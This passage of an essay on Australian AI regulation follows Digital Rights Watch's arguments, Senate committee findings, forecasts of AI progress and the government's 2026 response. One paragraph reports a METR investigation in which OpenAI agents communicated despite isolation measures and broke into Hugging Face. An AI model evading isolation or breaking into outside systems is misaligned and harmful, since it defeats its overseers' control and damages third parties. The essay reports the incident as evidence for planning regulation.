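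Forecasts made before these results provide a more direct test of hype. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. Company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. He estimates that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd had argued for rapid progress himself, so the result supports his view, but he also lists his own misses, most of which were too cautious. He found no large effect on employment or economic output so far, so optimistic claims about capability have held up much better than a promise of sudden prosperity would have.

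The strongest evidence of acceleration is also the hardest for outsiders to check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to this summary, capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The public therefore has to rely on METR's word about evidence that Anthropic controls. The new regulator that Digital Rights Watch proposed, with powers to demand information, would be useful here, even though the charity had present harms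 in mind.

Faster progress does not by itself make AI dangerous. METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, offers more relevant evidence. It found that OpenAI agents had communicated despite the company's attempt to isolate them and had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In 2023 McCalman and colleagues could cite only theoretical evidence that models might evade human control. The break-in killed nobody and fell far short of human extinction, which may never happen. But it shows that an Australian regulator can reasonably plan now for a loss of control over AI agents.

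In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI do what people intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. A delay costs money, so it suggests that the company's warnings are more than marketing. It does not suggest much more, because the company gave up little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s ‘We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2’* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company that feared its technology might delay training, but so might one that had just sold shares to the public and wanted to look responsible.

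### Regurgitation and mathematics

Some of Floreani's remarks about what AI can do have held up less well than their political arguments. In the 2023 review of *Blood in the Machine*, Floreani wrote that the function of large language models such as GPT-4 is to "regurgitate the data it's been trained on", and that they could never do the imaginative work of writers and artists. Models do sometimes reproduce training data word for word. But in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The agents had no earlier proof to copy. In a December 2024 survey cited by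 Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind.

According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if he is right, constructing the proof took further work, and AI's solutions to hundreds of other open problems don't depend on his.

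However, Floreani was writing about imagining a different society, and proving a theorem is a poor test of that. A computer can check whether a proof is right, but nobody can check a novel or a vision of public ownership in the same way. METR's results on judgment suggest that this difference matters. The proofs do refute the reason Floreani gave, that a system trained on old material can only return it. Anyone who still believes that AI cannot do the work of Ursula K. Le Guin, one of the writers in the review, needs a different reason.

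### Present harms and better AI

A proof about fluids does not help a person whom the police arrest on a false match. A better model would not have fixed Robodebt, since a government can run an unlawful debt scheme with very simple software. Writers who object to companies training AI on their books without permission have the same complaint whether the model copies their sentences or learns from them. More sophisticated software would not help a renter who cannot find out how a landlord's software scored their application.

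Claims about error rates need checking more often. Digital Rights Watch told the Senate that only about one in seven live facial recognition matches by British police was correct. That figure came from a campaign group in May 2023, the police disputed it, and newer systems may be more accurate. If they are, fewer innocent people will face arrest, but the police will also be able to track everyone more reliably. The charity recognised this risk, writing that facial recognition is especially harmful where people perceive it as highly effective.

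Deepfakes become more harmful as generative AI improves, because more convincing fakes are easier to use for fraud or abuse. Digital Rights Watch lists them among the harms already happening, while Good Ancestors lists them among present harms that better AI will intensify, so a minister acting on either list would have to address them.

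## Reception and Australian policy

An Australian Senate committee cited Digital Rights Watch several times in its 2024 report on AI, and on some points it recommended what the charity wanted. The passages that cite the charity do not name Floreani, and the committee's response to the charity's policy proposals does not show how readers received Floreani's essays.

In January 2024 the Australian government doubted that existing law was adequate for regulating AI, but by March 2026 it had decided to keep existing law as the foundation of its approach.

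### From consultation to guardrails

The industry department's 2023 consultation drew 510 submissions, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of the later Senate report. In its January 2024 reply, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, the Australian Government accepted that existing laws probably did too little to prevent harm from AI before it happened. It promised to consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses, where harm may be impossible to reverse, and to leave low-risk uses largely alone.

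Like many others, Digital Rights Watch had asked for a dedicated AI law. Consumer groups and academics tended to want new legislation, while industry groups preferred to adjust existing laws. Some submissions also proposed banning behavioural manipulation, social scoring and widespread real-time facial recognition, a list similar to the one the charity had taken from the European Union's AI Act. Because so many people made similar requests, nobody can trace the government's position to one charity's paper.

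The government reported the proposed bans but promised safeguards only for "legitimate, high-risk settings". That wording implies someone has already decided which uses are legitimate, a decision Floreani wants the public to make.

Most of the immediate steps were voluntary, including a safety standard and options for labelling AI-generated material. In its 2023 paper, Digital Rights Watch had called Australia's existing voluntary AI principles "functionally ineffective" and cited research finding that such codes hardly change what engineers do.

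In September 2024, the industry department proposed a firmer plan, with ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI. These would require companies to test their systems, maintain human oversight and let people challenge the results. The department called the current regulatory system "not fit for purpose" and offered three ways to give the guardrails legal force: amending laws sector by sector, passing a framework law, or passing an AI Act for the whole economy.

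Digital Rights Watch broadly supported the plan. In its October 2024 reply, attached to its *Submission to the Treasury* (2024), it objected that the plan lacked a clear approach to enforcement. It also wanted an early assessment of "whether certain tools should be developed and deployed at all", even if they complied with every guardrail. This would make the politics of refusal part of the regulatory process. For example, a regulator could decide that landlords should not score tenants, even if a scoring system was accurate, well documented and open to appeal. The charity did not explain what standard the regulator should apply. Its contacts for these papers were its chair, Elizabeth O'Shea, and its digital rights advocate, Kate Bower.

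The Treasury paper concerned consumer law. The charity wrote that people know something is wrong when a toaster doesn't toast, but they can hardly judge whether an AI product works. It suggested presuming in some cases that a defective product had caused the harm, so that the customer would not have to prove it. That would ease the problem of proof that the charity had raised with the Senate.

### The Senate committee

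The Senate set up its committee in March 2024. It received 245 public submissions and held six public hearings, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*. The committee's *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, November 2024) recommended a dedicated, economy-wide law for high-risk AI that would count general-purpose models, including large language models, as high-risk.

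Both recommendations are close to the charity's position. Digital Rights Watch had criticised the EU for leaving generative models out of its high-risk category. But the committee's own reasons for including them came largely from questioning Amazon, Google and Meta. Senators gave Google a list of 28 products and asked which had supplied user data to train its AI. Google replied that it trained on publicly available data and referred them to its privacy policy. Meta confirmed that it had used public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. When senators asked whether someone posting in 2007 could have knowingly agreed to this, Meta's privacy policy director said, "I can't speak to what people did or did not know."

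The welfare recipients in Floreani's privacy essay could not afford to refuse. Meta's users had no chance to refuse in 2007, because their posts were not yet being used in this way.

The committee discussed the charity's proposals most fully in another chapter of the report, the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*. The committee described the charity's case for a federal Human Rights Act, a charter of digital rights and a new AI regulator, and its support for banning very high-risk systems. It also described the proposal that AI developers disclose their training data, though two footnotes mistakenly credit this to Human Rights Watch. An industry association opposed greater disclosure, arguing that a company which had spent tens of billions of dollars on a model should not have to share its algorithm with everyone. This is a fair objection to publishing the algorithm, but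 the charity had asked only for the data sources and the instructions used in training.

In the same chapter, the committee recommended that people have a right to ask how an organisation reached a largely automated decision about them. It also backed a body to monitor automated decisions in government services. It took these ideas from a review of the Privacy Act and the royal commission into Robodebt. The right to information resembles one of the charity's requests, but the committee did not recommend the right to opt out that the charity also wanted. The monitoring body would cover only government services, so it would not oversee private companies that rank rental applicants.

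Some witnesses thought critics had the problem of bias backwards. Anton van den Hengel, a professor at the University of Adelaide, argued that people are inherently biased too, and that a machine's bias is easier to measure and correct. He has a point, since an auditor can give software a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, which nobody could do with a human recruiter. The ADM+S Centre, where Floreani is a doctoral researcher, replied that even the largest technology companies struggle to remove bias by correcting a system's output. An audit also requires access to the software, which rejected applicants don't have. Van den Hengel's argument is therefore a good reason to create the regulator that Digital Rights Watch proposed.

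The charity had warned the senators against letting talk of extinction distract them. The senators wrote briefly about catastrophic risk and at much greater length about bias, privacy and secrecy about training data. One submission complicates the charity's warning, because concern about extinction led a group to demand the kind of refusal that Floreani defends. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about human extinction, asked for a ban on generative AI in critical infrastructure and government services because developers cannot explain the technology's decisions. The ban would apply now and would keep chatbots out of welfare offices.

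Two Coalition senators on the committee, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented. In *Dissenting report*, they called governing AI one of the century's greatest policy challenges. They wanted to protect national security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without losing the opportunities AI offers.

### The charity's case in 2025

In March 2025, another Digital Rights Watch author continued the organisation's argument against technological inevitability in *The Fight for Digital Rights in the Age of AI* (Gledhill-Tucker, 2025). Gledhill-Tucker quoted Australia's new chief scientist as saying at an event that "AI is going to happen, no matter what we do". At the same event, the industry minister, Ed Husic, described a lack of trust in technology as a handbrake that Australia needed to release. Gledhill-Tucker objected that Husic treated distrust as the problem when the fault lay in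 the technology.

The article calls technological determinism a "thought-terminating cliche" and gives the metaverse and NFTs (tradeable digital certificates of ownership) as examples of technologies whose promoters overpromised. These examples show that confident predictions can fail, but they are poor guides to AI. The metaverse and NFTs faded when most people had little use for them, whereas ChatGPT has kept gaining users. Gledhill-Tucker also described the makers of language models as looking for a business model and thought another "AI winter", a period of lost interest and funding, might come. Growth in the models' users and abilities has since made such a winter look unlikely.

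The legal argument has lasted better. Gledhill-Tucker wanted an enforceable AI law but emphasised privacy reform, because most AI rules apply only when a system affects somebody, while limits on collecting and reusing data apply earlier. The main example is Robodebt, in which officials used income information that people had supplied for their tax returns to claim welfare debts. The scheme increased such interventions from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. Gledhill-Tucker hoped that a requirement to use personal information fairly and reasonably would make another scheme like it impossible. That seems too hopeful, since Robodebt was already unlawful when it went ahead. A new test would need a regulator willing to enforce it against the government.

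The article is less careful about bans. Its list of AI applications that "do not have a place in our society" includes uses in healthcare, education and policing that pose a high risk to human rights. The EU's law, which Gledhill-Tucker cites as a model, allows many high-risk uses under strict conditions. The charity itself had told the Senate that AI might do immense good by detecting disease early, and a diagnostic tool can be both useful and high-risk.

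Gledhill-Tucker attacked hype about AI's benefits but did not repeat Digital Rights Watch's complaint about fear of extinction. The article also suggested that Australia consider publicly owned computing power if it was going to spend public money on data centres. Floreani had also wanted publicly owned technology, and computing power is at least something a government could buy. Six months later, the charity said in its *Submission on Data and Digital Technology to Productivity Commission* (2025) that it was excited by digital technology's possibilities and worried about what powerful companies and governments would do with it.

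### The government's answer

The government released a National AI Plan in December 2025 and responded to the Senate committee three months later. In its response, the Australian Government (2026) wrote that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with the risks of AI. It did not propose the dedicated law that the committee had recommended or mention the ten guardrails. It also did not explain why it would now rely mainly on laws that its own department had found unfit for purpose in 2024. It listed some legal changes, including a 2024 amendment clarifying that the offence of sharing sexual material without consent covers deepfakes, and a planned duty on technology companies to make their products safer.

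The government also ruled out a copyright exception that would have let AI developers mine creative work without permission, and it promised to restrict access to "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. These are refusals of particular practices, much like the limits Hollywood writers won from the studios. The government did not mention facial recognition, although Digital Rights Watch had twice asked for restrictions on it.

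Instead of creating a new regulator, the government funded an AI Safety Institute with A$29.8 million over four years. The institute will test frontier models and advise ministers and regulators, but it "will not be a regulator". Good Ancestors had asked for an institute to do such testing, but the funding was not a clear win for groups concerned about extinction risk, because the government did not offer the new law on frontier development that the Gradient Institute had wanted. Groups worried about present harms and groups worried about future ones had both asked for binding rules, but the government preferred to rely on existing law.

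The government's language supports part of Floreani's critique. It compared AI to electricity and the internet, and offered a million free places on a short online course about adopting AI. It also wrote that Australia would need "deliberate policy choices" to gain the benefits, so it did not believe the outcome was fixed. But most of the choices it described were about how to adopt AI rather than whether to.

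The government's expectations about AI's effect on jobs were too cautious. It cited an estimate that only 4% of Australian workers were in occupations highly exposed to automation, and that the largest effects on employment were at least a decade away. The estimate relied on the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since far surpassed. Digital Rights Watch had feared that exaggerated claims about AI would distort Australian policy, but on jobs the government planned for much weaker AI than people were already using.

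One reform applies directly to Floreani's work on renting. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of important decisions they have largely automated, and what personal information they use to make them. Most real estate agents remain exempt. Where an agent is covered, a renter still has to find the right paragraph in the policy. The Senate committee cited a study which found that reading every privacy policy an average Australian encounters would take 46 hours a month. A renter who finds the paragraph will learn that software helps to choose tenants, but not why it gave them a low score. The government agreed in 2023 to a right to request such an explanation, but in March 2026 it was still considering that right.
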